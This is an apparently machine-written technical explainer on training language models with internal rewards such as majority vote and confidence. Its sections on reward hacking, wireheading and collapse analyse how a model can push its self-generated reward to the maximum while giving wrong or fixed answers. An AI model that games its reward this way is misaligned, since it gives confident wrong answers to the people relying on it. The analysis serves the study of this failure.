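# Reward Hacking and Collapse in Fully Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Reasoning

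## Training a reasoning model on its own signals

Reinforcement learning with internal rewards trains a language model to reason without giving it correct answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores each attempt by a property of the model's own output, such as how many attempts end in the same answer or how much probability the model gave to the words it produced. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In the spring of 2025, several research groups reported that this raised accuracy in mathematics about as much as training with an answer key. In longer runs since then, the gains have often been lost, with accuracy sometimes ending below its starting point while the score keeps rising.

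### Policy, rollout, reward and advantage

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

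Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, $|y|$ for the length of the response, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called the policy. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. On a maths problem, it usually consists of written reasoning and a final answer in a marked box, where a program can find it.

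A reward is a number that a scoring rule assigns to a rollout, and training adjusts $\theta$ to increase the expected reward. For mathematics, the usual choice is a gold reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches a known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and have used it to train well-known reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

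The raw reward is a poor guide to how strongly a rollout should count. A correct answer means little on a problem that the policy nearly always solves and a good deal on one that it nearly always fails. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the policy could expect to do on that prompt. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate this expectation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath model, has no critic, and that saves a good deal of memory. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one with the rest of its group:

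$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. An unnecessary step in a correct solution therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

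### One step of GRPO on one problem

Suppose the policy is asked how many positive whole numbers divide 360. Since $360 = 2^3 \cdot 3^2 \cdot 5$, the answer is $(3+1)(2+1)(1+1) = 24$. A common mistake is to multiply the exponents without adding one to each, which gives 6. The policy produces eight rollouts, the group size Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used in *No Free Lunch*. Four rollouts give 6, three give 24, and one gives 23 because it leaves out 360 itself.

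With a gold reward, the three rollouts that end in 24 receive 1 and the other five receive 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx 1.29$, and each wrong one has an advantage of about $-0.77$.

The optimiser now changes the parameters to increase an average score. Each token $t$ of each rollout $i$ contributes the quantity below, which GRPO averages over the tokens of a rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, and finally over many prompts:

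$$\min\big[c_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(c_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio $c_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated policy gives to a token, divided by the token's probability when the rollout was sampled. It starts at 1. A positive advantage pushes it up and a negative advantage pushes it down, so the steps that led to 24 become more likely and the steps that led to 6 or 23 become less likely. Clipping limits this change. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a correct rollout by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. The last term is a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model before training.

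A majority-vote reward changes only the scoring. *TTRL* ("test-time reinforcement learning"; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the most frequent final answer in the group as a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct. Rollouts that match the pseudo-label receive 1 and the rest receive 0. Despite the name "majority vote", the most frequent answer wins even with less than half the votes. In the example, the pseudo-label is 6. The average reward and the standard deviation are now both 0.5, so the four rollouts ending in 6 get an advantage of $+1$ and all the others, including the three correct ones, get $-1$. The update now makes the slip more likely and the correct method less likely.

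If five of the eight rollouts had ended in 24, the vote would have picked 24, and every reward and advantage would have matched those from the answer key. GRPO with a majority vote is therefore the same algorithm as GRPO with a gold reward on any problem where the most frequent answer is right. The two are also equivalent when all eight rollouts give the same answer, right or wrong, because every reward is then equal, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) lists this lack of signal as one of GRPO's limitations.

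### Why researchers want to drop the answer key

One motive for training a model on its own signals is the cost of external rewards. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) points out that in mathematics a gold reward needs experts to annotate solutions, while in programming it needs thorough test suites and a place to run them. These rewards are also specific to the domain they were built for. Unlabelled questions are far cheaper, and users of a deployed model supply them for free. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares the hope of learning from unlabelled questions to the history of pre-training, in which models improved by training on ever more unlabelled text.

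The other motive is to train models on problems whose answers nobody can check. As models reach or pass expert level in a specialised field, He and colleagues argue, reliable correct answers become harder to obtain, however much is spent. A milder form of this problem arises when a deployed model meets a new domain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that such a domain may have neither labelled data nor a dependable checker.

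The published experiments are much more relevant to cost than to problems whose answers can't be checked. They use problems with known answers, which the researchers withheld from the reward and then used to measure accuracy. This is the only practical way to test the method, but whether it works on problems that can't be checked has to be extrapolated from the results.

There is reason to expect some improvement because, empirically, a model's confidence and the agreement among its samples tend to go with correct answers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be correct when it is confident. The argument for voting is similar. Correct reasoning tends to arrive at one answer, while mistakes can scatter over many, so the most frequent answer is right more often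 than a single sample. Both regularities hold on average over problems that the model can already partly handle, but not for every problem, as the four votes for 6 show.

### Internal rewards and outside checkers

"Fully unsupervised" here describes training that uses only internal rewards, which depend solely on the policy's own outputs or probabilities. There are two types of internal reward discussed here. An agreement reward is given for reaching the same final answer as the model's other rollouts, and a confidence reward is given for high probability or low entropy on the model's own tokens. He and colleagues call these types "ensemble-based" and "certainty-based".

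Other rewards also need no human labels but come from a check outside the model. A Python interpreter can run a program against its tests. Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, can accept or reject a proof within seconds, even if the proof took years to find. A numerical routine can check a proposed indefinite integral against the original function at a few points. These methods all rely on solutions being easier to check than to produce. A related group of methods rewards a model for predicting the next words of existing text, using the text as the correct answer.

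The distinction between internal rewards and outside checkers matters because He and colleagues count both as "unsupervised". Each policy update shifts the vote among rollouts but doesn't change how an interpreter scores a given answer, so success with Lean is not evidence that voting works. Some methods combine the two kinds of reward. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rollouts vote, but evidence from an external tool can overturn a popular wrong answer. Some systems also have the model write its own problems or grade its own solutions, with or without an outside check.

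Even training runs with a purely internal reward usually depend on some human knowledge. People wrote the questions and most of the text from which the model first learned. Other human input is easier to overlook. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, define "unsupervised" as not relying on questions paired with correct answers or valid reasoning. However, they discarded general-knowledge questions with overlong reference answers, and they used the length of a much larger model's responses to screen out hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues used validation results to decide when to stop their reinforcement learning runs early. These choices do not put labels into the reward, but they can affect which model a paper reports. The stopping point matters a great deal for a method whose gains can reverse.

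### The formulas

Most of the early work uses one of five internal rewards. TTRL uses the majority vote. EMPO (entropy minimised policy optimisation), from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, rewards agreement in meaning. EM-RL, from Agarwal and colleagues, has two versions, one using token-level entropy and the other using the log-probability of the whole sequence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed RENT, which also uses token-level entropy. Intuitor, from Zhao and colleagues, uses a quantity called self-certainty.

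In the table, $a_i$ is the final answer of rollout $y_i$, and $\hat{a}$ is the most frequent answer in the group. $C(y_i)$ is the set of rollouts that mean the same as $y_i$. $H$ is Shannon entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | Plain reading |
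|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (TTRL) | $r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$ | One point for giving the group's most frequent answer, otherwise nothing |
| Semantic-cluster agreement (EMPO) | $r(y_i) = \lvert C(y_i) \rvert / G$ | The share of the group that gave an answer with the same meaning |
| Token-level entropy (RENT, EM-RL) | $r(y) = -\frac{1}{\lvert y \rvert}\sum_t H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}))$ | High when the model had little doubt about the next token, on average over the response |
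| Sequence log-probability (EM-RL) | $r(y) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | High when the model considered this exact response likely |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | $r(y) = \frac{1}{\lvert y \rvert}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}))$ | High when the next-token distributions were far from an even spread over the vocabulary |

EMPO's reward is a graded form of the vote. In the example of the divisors of 360, the four rollouts ending in 6 receive 0.5, the three ending in 24 receive 0.375 and the one ending in 23 receives 0.125. After normalisation the advantages are about $+0.77$, $-0.26$ and $-2.32$. The correct answer, 24, is still penalised, though much less than under the all-or-nothing vote, and the isolated answer takes most of the penalty. For mathematics, regular expressions sort the answers into clusters. For free-form questions, a small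 language model can judge whether two responses mean the same, so the method can be used where a literal vote cannot. EMPO also skips any prompt on which the entropy over clusters is very high or very low, to guard against the policy settling on confident wrong answers.

Agreement rewards need several rollouts and a way to tell whether two answers match. Agarwal and colleagues could not apply voting to code generation because two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. A confidence reward can be applied to any text because it needs only the probabilities the model computed while generating it.

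Whether a confidence reward is summed or averaged over the tokens of a response can change which response ranks higher. The original EM-RL formulas use a sum. RENT uses an average, as the table does for token-level entropy, and *No Free Lunch* introduced the same division by length for sequence log-probability. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a summed log-probability of about $-10.5$, while a response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has about $-15.4$. The short response ranks higher by the sum, but the long one ranks higher by the average, at $-0.05$ per token against $-0.11$.

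Rewarding low entropy and rewarding high self-certainty both favour peaked distributions, but the two measures weigh tokens differently. Entropy weighs each token by its own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it responds strongly to how unlikely those tokens are. For example, if a vocabulary has four words with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If the first word stays at 0.97 and the others change to 0.0299, 0.00005 and 0.00005, entropy drops slightly, to 0.14, while self-certainty more than doubles, to 4.45. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy-based measures.

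### The first results

The early results look strong, and the cleanest come from models tested on different questions from those they were trained on. Zhang, Wu and their co-authors used EMPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 20,000 unlabelled maths problems. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 32.1% to 50.1%.

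Agarwal and colleagues reported that the token-entropy version of EM-RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's mathematics average from 24.9% to 42.9%. They identify the model as the mathematics variant in their description of the set-up but as the general one in their results table. In the same comparison, two algorithms trained with labels, GRPO and RLOO, reached 42.1% and 43.9%. Gains on Llama-3.1-8B were smaller, which they attributed to that model's weaker mathematical ability before training.

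The comparison was more mixed for Intuitor. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset and tested it on MATH500, 500 held-out problems from the same dataset. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for both the gold reward and a vote. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the gold reward lowered it to 8.5%.

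TTRL and RENT produced the most striking results in a looser setup, where the model mostly trains on the test questions without their answers. With TTRL, Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. They sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The gain amounts to about eight more problems solved. The same model's score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Training on one benchmark also improved accuracy on others, so memorising the pseudo-labels cannot fully explain the gains.

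A simpler explanation for part of the gains is that the models learned to present their answers properly. A base model, which has had no training in following instructions, often fails a benchmark because it rambles or leaves out the answer box. Zhao and colleagues' smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, started at 0.2% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and reached 71.1% after training with Intuitor. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic during that training. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues separated formatting failures from wrong answers and found that better instruction-following accounted for most of the early improvement, while reasoning improved only slightly.

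As a control, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 11.0% before training, 13.9% with the format reward and 27.0% with RENT. On MATH500, the figures were 76.2%, 77.4% and 82.3%. On GSM8K, the only benchmark where they trained and tested on different questions, the format reward scored slightly higher than RENT (91.1% against 90.0%). Formatting therefore explains all of the gain in some settings but only a small part in others, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without this control.

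All of these experiments used open models, many from the Qwen family, and most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues extended Intuitor to 14 billion, as did Zhang, Wu and their co-authors with EMPO. The largest model in the TTRL experiments was Qwen2.5-32B, whose average over four benchmarks rose from 32.4% to 51.1%. Zuo and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more because their votes are more often right. The main experiments in the broadest later comparison of internal rewards, by He and colleagues in 2026, used a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

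## What counts as reward hacking, collapse, entropy loss and error amplification

Researchers describe the failures of internal rewards with overlapping terms. He and colleagues, for example, classify a drift towards ever shorter answers as both a "length collapse" and a form of reward hacking. They also use the term "model collapse", which other researchers had already applied to a problem that involves no reward. Each term needs its own definition because a training run can show one of these failures without the others, and a loss of variety in the answers may be harmless.

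### Reward hacking

Reward hacking here means raising the measured reward in a way that lowers performance on the task it stands in for. The measured reward is usually called the proxy, and the true reward is what people actually want. When a majority vote sets the reward on maths problems, the proxy is agreement with the majority answer and the true reward is correctness.

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward and the average true reward of a policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

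$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

In other words, changing the policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

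Few proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every policy, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. They add that using a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee that training will find the harmful change.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before training. They wanted to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Training on the negative of the true reward will produce bad behaviour, for example, but nobody would call that hacking. They also wanted a threshold, because a policy can turn out mediocre without having hacked anything. Under their definition, a proxy must have a positive correlation with the true reward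 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. For a model that answers one question at a time, these are prompts and complete responses. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for such a proxy, does worse than the base policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars receive a reward based on the average speed of traffic. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. After optimisation, the cars block the on-ramps, which lets the highway traffic move freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The researchers also use the correlation to derive a bound on the damage for policies that stay close to the base policy.

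*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this second definition as less strict. The difference matters for runs that improve and then decline. Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 45% and then falls to 35%, while the internal reward rises throughout. The policies at 45% and 35% satisfy Skalse and colleagues' condition. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has occurred, because accuracy never fell below its starting point. The broader sense used here includes the later decline.

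### When the policy computes its own proxy

Both groups assume a fixed reward function, which gives a response the same score whichever policy produced it. Internal rewards change with the policy. In the problem about the divisors of 360, the answer 6 earns a reward of 1 when most of the policy's rollouts end in 6, and 0 when most end in 24.

The definition of Skalse and colleagues still applies, because it only compares the average rewards of two policies. A policy that always answers 6 has a vote reward of 1 and an accuracy of 0, while a policy that gives the correct answer, 24, in 60% of its rollouts scores about 0.6 on both. Moving from the second policy to the first raises the vote reward and lowers accuracy, so the vote is hackable on this problem. Their theorem does not apply to the vote, because its proof relies on average reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action.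 This linearity means that an even mixture of two policies earns the average of their rewards, which is true of a fixed reward. Under the vote, "always 6" and "always 24" each earn 1, but an even mixture of them earns about 0.5.

Applying the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues requires deciding which policy supplies the votes. If the base policy supplies them throughout training, the policy with the highest reward gives the base policy's most frequent answer to every question. Its accuracy equals that of the base policy's majority vote, so hacking occurs only if voting is less accurate than a single sample over the whole set of questions. If the current policy supplies the votes, any policy that always gives the same answer to a question earns the full reward, even if the answer is wrong. The vote is then hackable whenever the base policy's accuracy is above zero. Actual training falls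 between these two cases because it holds the current votes fixed during an update and then takes new ones.

Whether the vote qualifies as a proxy also depends on which questions are included. On the divisor problem alone, the correlation between matching the vote and being correct is about $-0.77$ across the eight rollouts, so the vote does not qualify. Adding three problems on which seven of the eight rollouts are correct raises the correlation to about $+0.39$ over all 32 rollouts, and the vote then qualifies.

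### Wireheading

Wireheading means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. It differs from ordinary reward hacking, in which the reward measures what its designer built it to measure but is a poor proxy for the goal.

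They make the distinction precise by separating the state of the world from the observation that the reward depends on. A task-focused action can change the observation only by changing the state, whereas a wireheading action changes the observation directly. In the clearest case for a language model, the model writes both a response and a grade for it, and the grade is the reward. The model can then earn the full reward by writing the top grade, even if the response is nonsense.

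Majority voting is harder to classify because it has no separate grading action. Each rollout is both an attempt at the problem and a vote on what counts as correct. A single rollout has little influence over the result, but an update changes the whole distribution that later votes come from. In any case, Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary between tampering with a reward and exploiting it somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too.

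The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward. By this test, voting is closer to wireheading, because all the votes still come from the policy however the voting rule is refined. Neither term requires the model to intend anything, since repeated updates towards higher reward are enough to produce either behaviour.

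### Entropy loss, error amplification and collapse

Entropy loss is a fall in the variety of a model's responses to the same prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate this variety from the extent to which responses depend on the prompt. They studied the reasoning text of agents that act over several turns, but the identity they use holds for any output $Z$ and input $X$:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

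The total variety of outputs, $H(Z)$, is the sum of $H(Z \mid X)$ and $I(X;Z)$. Entropy loss is a fall in $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety that remains once the prompt is known. $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, measures how much an output reveals about its prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that $H(Z \mid X)$ may fall simply because the model is getting better at the task. It can also stay high while $I(X;Z)$ drops towards zero. The model then produces varied text that would fit any prompt equally well, which they call "template collapse".

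Error amplification is a model's growing confidence, on an individual problem, in a wrong answer it already favoured before training. Collapse is a large, lasting fall in overall task accuracy as the policy settles into degenerate responses, such as endless repetition. Template collapse therefore counts as collapse in this sense only if accuracy also falls.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows that error amplification can occur without collapse, which is why the two need separate names. They sampled 64 responses to each problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then trained the model with a majority-vote reward on 32 problems for which the most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After about 100 steps, training had amplified errors on nearly every problem and none of the pseudo-labels was right, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems outside the training data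 had gone up.

Elsewhere in the same work, He and colleagues date a model's collapse to the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose vote reward equals the gold reward, so it is zero when all rollouts on every training problem agree on a wrong answer. A run like the one on 32 problems can therefore count as collapsed by this measure while the model improves on other problems.

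### The older meaning of "model collapse"

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses "model collapse" for a different process, in which each new model learns to imitate data generated by the previous one. No reward favours some outputs over others. In the early stage, the models lose information about rare kinds of data. In the late stage, they blend distinct kinds together and converge on a distribution that barely resembles the original.

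Even in that field, the term has no settled meaning. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 publications and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Two research groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which a model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group counted any increase in error as collapse, while the other required the error to grow without limit.

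One of the paper's examples also shows the difference between lost variety and lost accuracy. Suppose someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The curve narrows over time, and its average distance from the original grows without limit. The distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random, not because the curve narrows.

### Four constructed cases

The invented cases below test the definitions. Each has 64 problems, no two with the same correct answer. Before training, the model gives three different answers to each problem, in 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of its rollouts, and no answer appears on more than one problem. After training, it gives only one answer to each problem.

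- **Uniformly right:** the most frequent answer was right on all 64 problems, and the model now always gives it.
- **Sure of its errors:** the most frequent answer was wrong on all 64 problems, and the right one came second. The model now always gives the wrong one.
- **Same answer to everything:** the most frequent answer was right on all 64 problems, but the model now gives a single answer to every question. It happens to be right once.
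- **Better but narrower:** the most frequent answer was right on 48 problems and wrong on 16, where the right one came second. The model now always gives the most frequent answer.

The internal reward is the average majority-vote reward with a large group of rollouts. Variety is $H(Z \mid X)$ and dependence on the prompt is $I(X;Z)$, both calculated for final answers, in bits. With 64 equally common problems, dependence is at most 6 bits. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

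| Case | Internal reward | Accuracy | Pass@8 | Variety | Dependence on prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly right | 0.50 → 1.00 | 50% → 100% | 99.6% → 100% | 1.41 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| Sure of its errors | 0.50 → 1.00 | 37.5% → 0% | 97.7% → 0% | 1.41 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| Same answer to everything | 0.50 → 1.00 | 50% → 1.6% | 99.6% → 1.6% | 1.41 → 0 | 6 → 0 |
| Better but narrower | 0.50 → 1.00 | 46.9% → 75% | 99.1% → 75% | 1.41 → 0 | 6 → 6 |

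The internal reward and the variety change in exactly the same way in all four cases, so neither can tell success from failure here.

The uniformly right model shows entropy loss and none of the other failures. It did not hack the reward, but the vote is still hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because a consistently wrong policy would have earned as much reward as this one and more than the original. One of the eight definitions of model collapse collected by Schaeffer and colleagues equates it with vanishing variety, and would class this model as collapsed even though all its answers are right.

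When the model comes to assign high probability to its wrong answers, both entropy loss and error amplification have occurred. This change also meets Skalse and colleagues' condition, because the proxy rose while accuracy fell. It is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the vote was negatively correlated with correctness from the start and so never qualified as a proxy. It is also debatable whether the change is a collapse. "Error amplification" is more informative than "collapse" here, because accuracy has fallen to zero but the answers are still specific to each question and may come with coherent reasoning.

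The model that gives the same answer to everything shows both collapse and entropy loss. It does not show error amplification, because it originally favoured the right answers. It meets Skalse and colleagues' condition for hacking. Whether it meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on which policy's votes set the reward. If the current policy's votes set it, the reward doubled while accuracy fell far below the base policy's, which is reward hacking. If the original policy's votes still set it, the new policy would match them on only one problem in 64. Its proxy reward would have fallen from 0.50 to about 0.016, so the policy could not be the result of successfully optimising that proxy.

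The better but narrower model combines the first two cases. It shows entropy loss on all 64 problems and error amplification on 16 of them, but no collapse. If the goal is an accurate single answer, the change isn't reward hacking under either definition. It can be reward hacking if the goal is to sample eight solutions and have a checker pick a correct one. Pass@8 is then the true objective, and it fell from 99.1% to 75% while the internal reward doubled.

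## Why a self-generated reward can be maximised without correct answers

In the four constructed cases above, the internal reward rose from 0.50 to 1.00 whether the model's answers became right or wrong. An argument with four premises explains how this can happen in practice:

1. An internal reward depends only on the policy's outputs and probabilities.
2. It is therefore the same whichever answer is true, so information about the truth has to come from the model as it was before training.
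3. A policy that gives one fixed answer to every question earns the maximum agreement reward.
4. Training moves towards such a policy when it is easier to reach than one that solves the problems.

The first premise is true by definition and the third is arithmetic. The argument's practical importance depends on how much knowledge the starting model already contains and on whether training drifts towards the fixed answer.

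### Changing the answer key

Suppose five of eight rollouts answer A and three answer B. Under a majority-vote reward, GRPO assigns an advantage of about $+0.77$ to each A rollout and $-1.29$ to each B rollout, whichever answer is correct. A reward based on the gold answer would give the same advantages if A were correct and exactly opposite ones if B were correct. Majority voting therefore trains the model in the wrong direction when B is correct, and the rollouts alone don't show whether this is happening.

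The same reasoning applies to a whole training run, because each update depends only on the current model, the questions and the random draws. Replacing every entry in the answer key would not change the final model, unless someone had used the key to choose a stopping point or a setting. This is also true of confidence rewards, since computing an entropy or a log-probability doesn't require the key.

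He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, rewarding high sequence log-probability. They tracked the model's default answer, which is the one it gives when it always takes the most probable next token. On 22 problems this answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident. It changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct during training, so the model's own probabilities favoured the right solution even when its default answer was wrong.

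### One answer for every question

With a large group of rollouts, the average majority-vote reward on a question $x$ is the probability of the policy's most common answer:

$$R(x) = \max_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the total probability of all responses that end in answer $a$. A solver whose answers agree 70% of the time earns a reward of 0.7, even if those answers are correct, while a policy that answers "0" to everything earns 1.0. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that giving the same response to every prompt is therefore optimal under this reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) also use the example of a model that answers "0" to all maths problems in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*.

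The fixed answer is one of many optima, because any policy that never varies its answer to a given question earns 1.0. The 30 answers in AIME 2024 are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ ways to assign one answer to each problem. All of them earn the full reward, including answering "0" every time, but only one is correct on every problem. Which optimum a run approaches depends on the initial model and on which changes in behaviour parameter updates produce most easily.

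Confidence rewards can also be maximised by wrong answers. If a model assigns probability 1 to every token it generates, the response has zero entropy and a log-probability of zero, so it gets the highest possible negative-entropy and log-probability rewards regardless of its content.

### When a majority is evidence

A reward that ignores the truth can still correlate with it. The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies to panels of language models. If each voter is right more often than chance and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows and approaches certainty. For 15 voters on a two-way question, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability

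$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{15-k} \approx 0.79$$

With 101 voters this rises to about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, however, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and it falls from being right 21% of the time with 15 voters to about 2% with 101.

When voters choose between A and B, they produce the same distribution of vote counts if A is true and they are right 60% of the time as if B is true and they are right 40% of the time. The counts alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. A five-to-three vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$ if voters are right 60% of the time, but divides them by 2.25 if voters are right 40% of the time. Treating a majority as evidence for its answer thus requires outside knowledge that the voters are better than chance on questions of this kind.

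This requirement is weaker on open-ended problems because wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and ten wrong answers have 7% each, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the right one. The early gains with voting suggest that the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer on many of the maths problems in those experiments.

### Why samples from one model are not independent voters

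The figure of 79% is calculated for voters with a 60% chance of being right on every question, but a language model's chance varies from question to question. Suppose it is right in 90% of its rollouts on six questions out of ten, and in 15% of its rollouts on the other four. Its average is still 60%. A vote among 15 rollouts is nearly always right on the six easier questions and nearly always wrong on the four harder ones, so its overall accuracy is also about 60%, no better than that of a single rollout.

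The sampling program does draw each rollout separately, and for one fixed question the draws are statistically independent. But they all come from the same distribution, with the same misconceptions. Across a set of questions, one wrong rollout is a sign that the question is hard for this model and that the other rollouts are probably wrong too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes, $\bar{X}$, when $N$ voters have average accuracy $p$ and average pairwise correlation $\rho$:

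$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

As voters are added, the variance shrinks towards zero if $\rho = 0$ but levels off at $p(1-p)\rho$ if $\rho$ is positive. The number of independent voters that would have the same variance is $N / (1 + (N-1)\rho)$. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.56, so the 15 rollouts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more rollouts would never raise that number above 1.8.

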